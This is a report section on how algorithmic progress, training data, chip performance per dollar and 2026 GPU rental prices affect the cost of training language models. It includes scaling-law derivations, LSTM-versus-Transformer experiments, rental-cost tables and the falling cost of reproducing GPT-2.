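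Benchmark scores capture the gains from post-training, but developers rarely publish how much compute it used. If a study leaves out this compute, a model that improved through a long reinforcement-learning run appears to have improved without extra compute. The few available figures are rough. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests. It also lists an informal, unexplained figure from Anthropic of 3-fold a year for post-training.

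In February 2026, Ho's best guess from the combined evidence was that the total training compute needed for a fixed capability, including post-training, falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The case for rapid progress is that methods with different weaknesses all allow for improvements of several-fold a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year.

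Ho also gave a reason to doubt the estimate of 10-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have grown a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Ho thought that better training data, and methods whose benefits grow with compute, probably explained much of it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay from February 2026, estimates that improvements in model design and training algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the correction of its scaling laws, have produced a total gain of at most about 10-fold, or about 30% a year. The essay also suggests that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. For example, if a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, engineers who bring it back to 60% have made a 1.5-fold improvement,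 but the growth in the company's compute may already include it.

Ho's estimate includes better data and post-training, which the 30% figure leaves out. A university can cheaply copy a new network design it reads about, but a company's training data is harder to copy, especially when the company has paid experts to write it.

### Frontier models in 2026

Progress may have sped up since the period most of these estimates cover. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied progress inside Anthropic in October 2026. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had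 between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. These figures measure capability, so they include the effect of extra compute as well as better methods.

Outsiders can see little of what caused the acceleration. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. Until somebody publishes or rediscovers these methods, universities may improve their efficiency more slowly than frontier labs do.

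According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that a large part of recent capability gains had come from better algorithms. Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and some used far less. McCandlish added that Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors, though it could not see their data.

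The disclosure also affects the statistical estimates, because outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. If they overestimated it by the same proportion every year, the estimated rate of progress would not change. If they overestimated it by a larger proportion for recent models than for older ones, the true rate would be faster than the published figures.

10²⁶ FLOP is still a lot of compute for academics. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a public supercomputer with 5,000 H100 chips would take 20 months to perform that much computation, and a university cluster with 500 would take more than 16 years. McCandlish still described compute as an important foundation of AI research and development, which includes the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

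The table lists the main estimates of the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a fixed performance level falls each year. It includes a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, which Epoch AI lists among those that use matched models. Some ranges are confidence intervals, and others show the spread between model families or capability bands.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
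| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Scaling law with a time term, pretraining only | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Capability scale and model families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct check | Lines through matched models | 10 | 2–400 |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Capability fitted to compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Scher | Mainly lines through matched models | 20 | 2–200 |
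| Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 | One pair of models on MMLU | none given | 2–5 |
| Amodei | Informal guess | 4 | none given |
| Anson Ho, February 2026 | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

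## The LSTM and Transformer experiments: do small budgets get the same gains?

The yearly factors above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If the saving grows with the size of the run, those factors overstate how much groups with small budgets have gained from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this possibility when they built their capability scale, but left testing it to future work. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new kinds of language model at a range of sizes. They wanted to explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain they could account for came from two changes that save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs.

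### Two network designs and two ways to spend compute

One change was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the standard network for language before 2017. It reads text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory at each step. A Transformer instead uses attention, which lets each token draw information directly from every earlier token. As *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, but a Transformer can process all the tokens in a training text at once, which suits modern chips.

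The other change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws implied that, for compute C, parameters should grow as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow at about the same rate, which means roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. DeepMind demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same training compute because it had learned from four times as much data (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Later studies traced the error in the 2020 rule partly to the small models it was based on.

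### Small changes to a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues first measured how much individual improvements contribute. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This is an easy target, equivalent to the loss from guessing among 200 equally likely tokens.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
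|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD (rules for updating the parameters) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (functions applied inside the layers) | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

The papers that introduced such techniques generally reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

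The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the individual gains, contrary to what most earlier work had assumed. When the team reverted four components at once to build a 2017-style Transformer, multiplying the individual results predicted a 3.55-fold difference in efficiency, but the actual difference was 1.33-fold. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team compared this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts were not designed for it, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

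### A gap that widens with compute

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They trained all the models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a budget within reach of most university groups.

To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach about 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The 2017-style Transformer improved with compute almost as quickly as the modern one, so the later refinements gave about the same proportional saving at every size tested.

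The widening gap follows from the slopes of the two scaling laws. Let a and b be constants, and let E again be the loss floor, which the team set at 1.9. The reducible loss, L − E, is

old method: L − E = a × C^(−α)

new method: L − E = b × C′^(−β)

where C and C′ are the compute each method uses. To find the compute at which they perform equally well, set the two right-hand sides equal and solve for C′:

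C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale, but if the new method's slope is steeper, the gain grows with scale.

The fitted slopes were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. The fitted lines give a gain of 7.1 over an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. With a hundred times as much compute, the gain is 3.6 times larger (100^0.28), or about 26. The Transformer would then need about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP.

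Developers today set a compute budget for the Transformer rather than the LSTM. The gain grows with that budget, C′, as C′^(β/α − 1), where the exponent is 0.39. Ten times the Transformer compute therefore makes the gain over an LSTM 2.4 times larger.

The switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule also saves more in large runs, though it does not simply change the slope. The team calculated the saving by putting both rules for dividing compute into the Chinchilla loss equation. By this calculation, a developer following the Kaplan rule would save almost nothing by switching at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but could cut compute 3.4-fold at 10²² FLOP and 7.3-fold at 10²³ FLOP. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted two years partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and finding it took an expensive series of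 such runs.

### From 20-fold to 3,360-fold

Gundlach and colleagues estimated total progress from 2012 to 2023 by extending the fitted lines to the compute of leading models. They also included the calculated Chinchilla saving, the smaller improvements and a twofold gain from mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The latest version of the study gives a total of 3,360-fold at the compute of leading models in 2023. The first version and the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning both give 6,930-fold.

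The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of about 1,270 to the total gain, and everything else contributes about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are naturally measured in logarithms, which gives the two changes 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. Over the 11 years, the average gain is 2.1-fold a year at the frontier but 1.3-fold a year for the small run.

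However, 10¹⁶ FLOP is tiny even by academic standards. An H100 at 40% utilisation would perform that much computation in 25 seconds, and the single group's eight-chip machine from the earlier budget table performs 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month. If the fitted lines hold up to that budget, such a group gets most of the benefit of the Transformer and about a threefold saving from the Chinchilla rule.

### Progress compared with what?

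When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. If a developer trained a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changed only the amount of compute, the gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, according to the first version of the study. The gain of the same models over an ordinary Transformer would stay at twofold, so the measured rate of progress would be zero.

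Byrnes argues that the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM at larger scales explains much of the eight-month halving time in the earlier statistical estimates. If that advantage grows tenfold as companies buy more chips, it would be counted in the estimates as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody has invented a better algorithm since 2017.

For a university trying to catch up, the right baseline is the method used to build the model it wants to match. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so a group matching it today gains from the Chinchilla rule, later refinements and better data, but not from the switch away from LSTMs. The 3,360-fold figure therefore greatly overstates the drop in the compute needed to reproduce a Transformer from 2020.

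### Why large developers may have gained more

Gundlach and colleagues concluded that algorithmic progress had helped large developers more than small ones. Suppose a company trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, 12,500 times as much as the single group's machine performs in a month. Based on the slopes, the company's reducible loss would be 47% lower than the group's if both used LSTMs, and 58% lower if both used Transformers. Both would have better models with Transformers, but the company's lead would be larger.

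Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion mainly by reviewing published results. They separated compute-dependent advances, which bring their main benefits in large runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at any size. Among the compute-dependent advances, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, based on translation systems, and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts. Their estimates for compute-independent techniques were smaller, at about 1.7 times each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which rescales values inside the network.

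Their own experiments give weaker support. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for a fixed number of steps. Two techniques they had classed as compute-dependent, both modified forms of attention, made the smaller model train less efficiently and had almost no effect on the larger one. The difference between the two sizes fits the theory, but neither technique improved training efficiency at either size. A combination of supposedly compute-independent techniques gave a gain of 3.48 on the smaller model but only 1.80 on the larger one. Some gains measured on small models may therefore shrink as models grow.

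Scale also matters for finding new methods. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary of the Chicago work, co-author Josephson (2025) argues that companies have an advantage in finding compute-dependent methods, because these can look useless or even harmful in small tests. Tom Davidson, who helped develop the compute-equivalent gain, objected that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though fewer experiments were close to frontier scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers have.

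In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggest this may be because compute budgets were growing, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that worked best under a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find more of these methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

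### How far the fitted lines can be trusted

Anson Ho, who led the study that produced the 22,000-fold estimate, found scale dependence plausible but objected to the long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho wrote of the first version that the experiments covered 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the LSTM runs stopping below 10¹⁷, while the conclusions extended to 10²³. The slopes might change over that range. Even the 29-fold gap relies partly on the fitted line, because an LSTM would need an estimated 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, more than any of the LSTM runs used.

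Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the difference between the slopes. When they kept the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and made the difference 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. The evidence for a widening gap is therefore much better than the evidence for the 3,360-fold figure.

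Poor tuning of the LSTM could exaggerate the difference in slopes. The team tuned the LSTM's learning rate at many sizes and checked that one layer worked better than two. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Most other settings came from a 2017 recipe for a model with 10 million parameters. The LSTM also learned from only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens in each passage. The 32-token limit may have held back the larger LSTMs. The team acknowledged that a full search of the settings at every size could narrow the gap.

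*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a change to Muon, a recent alternative to AdamW, and found that in small models about 90% of the reported advantage disappeared once unmodified Muon was tuned equally carefully. The remaining advantage grew with model size. Earlier studies disagree on whether network design affects the slope. One study of speech models found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, but a study of translation models found little difference between designs, including a hybrid of the two.

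### What better data does for small runs

Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, which matters for universities because better data can help small models a great deal. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, describes an experiment that combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Under the report's earlier assumptions, a run of that size costs about $20 on rented H100s.

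At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain, measured on ten fairly easy tests, and six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The newest recipe and data together gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year. This combined gain is well below both the product of the two separate gains and most estimates for the frontier, but all of it came after the switch to Transformers, from material that anyone can download.

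The benefit of better data may shrink in larger runs. A large model has more capacity to spare for poor text than a small one, and strict filtering may leave too little text for a long training run. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis from the research organisation Forethought, cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm with enough compute. If that holds generally, data filtering favours small budgets, the opposite of the pattern Gundlach's team found for network design.

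### Gains since 2023

The study covers progress only up to mid-2023. A reader of Byrnes's essay listed 15 techniques that the study had not tested, many of them used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and one of the study's authors replied that the newer ones fell outside its period. Byrnes found it suspicious that the first version explained so much of the 22,000-fold gain while leaving out so many techniques. The revised total is about 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate, so the omitted techniques could account for more of the gain.

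Mixture of experts is the clearest recent case of a gain that appears to grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant twofold saving, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that its advantage increased with compute and predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP for a well-chosen design. Forethought took this as a sign that the MIT study understated scale dependence. But *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes on theoretical grounds that in some conditions adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law and not its exponents, which would keep the proportional saving roughly fixed.

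The results for Muon are mixed. The scaling law in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) predicts that Muon will do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a speedup of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, and 20–30% for a new variant, whose advantage grew with longer training. The variant also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters. But a lower pretraining loss may not lead to a better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that AdamW models did better than Muon models after further training on specific tasks if the original training set was large enough. This reversal came sooner in larger models.

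Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward its successes. Forethought considers this likely but says nobody has measured the gain across a clean range of compute. Ho says capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. The recent evidence does not support one rule for all budgets, because mixture of experts seems to help large runs more, while data filtering seems to help small runs more.

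## Chip prices and the 2026 rise in rental costs

The cost of a training run also depends on how much computation a dollar buys. That amount has grown for nearly two decades for groups that buy chips, but it fell sharply in early 2026 for groups that rent them.

### Computation per dollar of chip price

Most research groups train on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed for computer graphics. In 2022, Epoch AI compared 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, and every 2.1 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used.

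A newer series from Epoch AI covers 2023 to 2025 and gives more weight to the chips on which buyers spent the most. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Across 24 chips, inflation-adjusted performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while H100s accounted for most spending, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivers 2.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100. A university that bought H100s in early 2024 gets none of that gain until it replaces them.

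Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. At that price, Google's TPU v6e looks almost six times as cost-effective as an H100, but no university can buy one for that amount. Most of the spending went to NVIDIA's chips, so the average mainly reflects NVIDIA's prices.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. The researchers collected data on 102 GPUs and chose the best performers of each year from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 68.7% a year and launch prices rose 22.7%, so speed per dollar grew about 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years, before adjustment for inflation. Epoch AI's comparable figure is 45%, but its series is short and ends just after a new generation became dominant, which probably makes the trend look faster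 than it is.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time in years | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best NVIDIA GPUs | 2007–2025 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 7 |

All of these are small beside the 181-fold gain over five years that an eight-month halving time implies for algorithms and data.

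### How number formats change the rate

Chips can store numbers in formats such as FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and need less circuitry, so a chip can process more of them at once. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. An operation counts as one FLOP in any of these formats, so a trend that switches to a shorter format combines gains from better chips with gains from less precise arithmetic.

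Measuring every chip in an older number format, by contrast, misses the speed gained from shorter formats. NVIDIA added hardware for FP16 in 2016 and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices in 2017, and together they raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses FP32 throughout and notes that modern training typically uses shorter formats, which run faster.

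The choice of number format matters most for recent chips. NVIDIA's B300, from 2025, has a peak of 14,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4, which is 14 times the 2022 H100's peak in FP16. In FP8, the B300 is only 2.3 times as fast, at 4,500 trillion against about 2,000 trillion. Speed doubles every nine months by the first comparison and every two and a half years by the second. "Huang's law", an optimistic rule of thumb named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also compares chips across formats, from FP16 down to FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it gives nearly twice their own rate of progress, and they doubt that chipmakers can keep moving to shorter formats.

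Epoch AI's spending-weighted series avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits then shows no gain. This may understate the gain for a group whose model trains just as well in the shorter format, since that group gets twice the computation for its money.

### Peak speed and usable speed

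All these figures are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if its data arrives from memory in time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts only the slower of arithmetic and data movement when timing each stage of a computation, because the two can overlap. Faster arithmetic therefore doesn't shorten a stage that is limited by data movement.

Waiting for data is becoming more of a problem. Among NVIDIA's best GPUs, memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and chip, grew 29.6% a year, less than half as fast as 16-bit arithmetic speed. Suppose a run spends 60 hours on arithmetic and 40 hours moving data, with no overlap. A chip with twice the peak speed but the same bandwidth would finish in 70 hours, not 50, and utilisation would fall from 60% to 43%.

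Limited memory bandwidth slows training less than it might, because the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for many tokens in a batch. Bandwidth still limits steps that do little arithmetic on each number, such as rescaling values between layers. In larger runs, slow links between chips (the interconnect) cause similar delays, so a cheap cluster can cost more per useful FLOP than an expensive one.

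Epoch AI checked its model against 111 tests of Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese AI model, on NVIDIA chips. It estimated that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed in the stages limited by arithmetic speed, but only 30% of their peak bandwidth in the other stages. These tests measured how fast a trained model answers requests, so they are only a rough guide to training.

### Rental prices from 2023 to early 2026

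Many groups rent chips instead of buying them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, surveys more than 100 suppliers and customers each month about the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract. According to the firm's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives price ranges with midpoints of about $3.05 for early 2023 and $2.40 for April 2026.

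A training run of 10²¹ FLOP takes about 700 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or just under four days on an eight-chip machine. Renting that time would have cost about $2,100 in early 2023. It cost about $1,190 at the October price and $1,650 at the March price, which is only about a fifth less than three years earlier.

Hardware progress of 49% a year would take about ten months to offset a price rise of this size. Algorithms and data would offset it in about four months if they improved 2.8-fold a year, or in nearly nine months at the 1.57-fold a year measured for public recipes and data in small runs.

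Prices also understate the shortage. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines contract prices with prices posted online, was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Suppliers of on-demand chips, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, seldom change their prices, so when demand rises, they run out of chips. Their H100s were sold out from February.

### Why rents rose

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the 2026 rise to demand for AI agents, image and video generation, and freely available models. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code generate large amounts of text as they work through long tasks. AI companies also renewed their contracts for old H100s, so fewer came back onto the market.

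Supply problems arose at the same time. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new installations.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to generate them was growing only 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are. Companies answering users' requests can rent the same chips that universities want for training, and the revenue helps them outbid universities.

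### Prices in late 2026

By autumn, the rental price of an H100 depended heavily on the seller. The $2.74 that EconoTimes reported for mid-October came from transactions at specialist cloud companies. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists rates from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Amazon's own price for blocks of time reserved and paid for in advance was $5.97 an hour.

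TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news report on SemiAnalysis's research, implies an even higher price of about $6.50 in late November for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The $2.74 used in this report's calculations is therefore near the low end of late-2026 prices.

Blackwell rents climbed faster. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, reported a price of $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in 60 days. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 in late November and the B300 at $10.85. These prices may not be comparable with the April figure. The B300 has 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so at $10.85 it is worse value for training than an H100 at $2.74, a quarter of the price, but better value than one at Amazon's $5.97.

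In November there were signs that rental prices were starting to fall. TMTPost reported that SpaceX, which rents out data centres, had cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what Anthropic and Google pay it for large ones. SpaceX was also offering new customers about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided not to keep, at around $5 an hour from early 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh argued in *AI* (2026) that restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of NVIDIA chips may free more capacity in the United States.

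SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk said that rentals of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Cheaper small rentals would help universities, few of which need more than 5,000 chips. But Musk was describing one seller's prices, and H100 and H200 rents rose in the same week.

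### Buying in bulk, owning and renting

Customers who commit for years pay much less per hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by their yearly price per megawatt of data-centre power. Contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million, and five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 GB300s. At that ratio, the short contracts cost roughly $9.50 per chip-hour and the five-year ones $2.30 to $4.45. The Dwarkesh Podcast's figure for OpenAI and Anthropic, $10–13 billion a year per gigawatt, converts to $2.40–3.10 per chip-hour, which is within the five-year range.

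Large companies wait too, but they can reserve chips long before they need them. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some AI companies agreed to pay more than 20% in advance on contracts longer than four years, which a research group on a three-year grant could hardly do.

Suppliers disagree about the price and delivery time of a server that a university could buy for itself. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) lists an eight-chip H100 server at $200,000–320,000, with a wait of 6 to 12 months. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* gives a price of $400,000 or more and a wait of two to three weeks. GMI Cloud rents out chips, so it has a reason to make buying look slow. Its server price is also exactly eight times its price for one chip, which leaves nothing for the rest of the machine, so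 $400,000 is the safer figure.

A $400,000 server used for four years costs $1.78 per chip-hour if it is busy 80% of the time. Electricity adds about 16 cents, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per chip and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which brings the total to $1.94. If the server is busy only 30% of the time, the total is $4.92. Cooling, networking, staff and the building are extra. Researchers who share the server may have to queue for it, but a rise in rental prices does not affect them.

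Groups that rent for short periods had the most trouble. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the suppliers it asked had none left. Some of the largest specialist suppliers had stopped renting out single machines, which are what a small research group is most likely to want.

The table shows the cost of the 10²¹ FLOP run for each kind of customer, assuming 40% utilisation throughout and a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s for Blackwell chips, which is half the B300's FP8 speed.

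| Customer | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a five-year Blackwell contract | $2.30–4.45 | $710–1,370 |
| University with its own H100 server, 80% busy | $1.94 | $1,360 |
| University with its own H100 server, 30% busy | $4.92 | $3,450 |
| Group renting H100s at the October 2026 transaction price | $2.74 | $1,920 |
| Group reserving H100s from Amazon | $5.97 | $4,190 |
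| Customer renting Blackwell chips for three to six months | $9.50 | $2,900 |

Computation on a busy university server costs close to the upper end of what a large company pays, while a group that rents H100s pays 1.4 to 6 times as much as the company for the same computation. Higher rents have strengthened the case for buying. An H100 in a $400,000 server would need 3.7 years of continuous use to cost less than renting at $1.70 an hour, but only 2.2 years at $2.74.

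## Reproducing GPT-2: from $43,000 to under $100

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is a well-documented example of how fewer FLOP, cheaper chips and higher utilisation reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. Karpathy has since trained several models that match GPT-2's performance and published the code and the costs.

### The bill from 2019 to 2026

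nanochat, Karpathy's training project, puts OpenAI's run at 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, at $8 an hour each:

32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

The $43,000 figure is an outsider's estimate at list prices, based on a 2019 Reddit thread and a public description of the model. Google charged $8 an hour for a device containing four TPU v3 chips, and the estimate is right if OpenAI used 32 of these devices. If it used 32 single chips, the cost would have been about $10,750.

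In July 2024, Karpathy trained a model the same size as GPT-2 in 24 hours on one machine with eight H100s, for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). By January 2026, a similar machine took 3.04 hours, which cost $73 at $24 an hour.

Karpathy called the drop from $43,008 to $73 a 600-fold reduction over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). His figures are correct to within rounding, since the ratio is 589 and its seventh root is 2.49. If the 2019 run used single chips, the cost fell only about 150-fold, or twofold a year.

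The record kept falling for another six weeks. The table combines the entries in nanochat with two later ones that the software company Apidog lists, and prices them all at $24 an hour.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First entry |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic in most layers |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Twice as many tokens per training step |
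| 4 March | 2.02 | $48 | A different text collection |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | Further changes of the same kind |

The agent tested changes on a smaller model, in runs of about five minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that 20 of its changes together made the larger model train 11% faster. With the last record, the cost had fallen nearly 1,100-fold in total, or 2.7-fold a year. That record still stood in June, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects. That month, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported a 1.3-fold speedup from automated research in a related contest, which compares the loss reached with a fixed compute budget.

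At Amazon's October price of $5.97 per chip-hour, the 1.65-hour run would cost $79.

### The CORE score

Karpathy uses the CORE score to judge whether a new model matches GPT-2. CORE comes from DataComp-LM, a research project on training data, and covers 22 tests, including a set of school science questions. It rescales the accuracy on each test so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1, then takes the average. On a test with four options per question, an accuracy of 44% becomes (0.44 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.25. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, which is on average about a quarter of the way from random guessing to a perfect result.

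Loss is a smoother measure, but it depends on the text used to calculate it. When Karpathy changed the dataset in March, the new model's loss was not comparable with those of earlier models.

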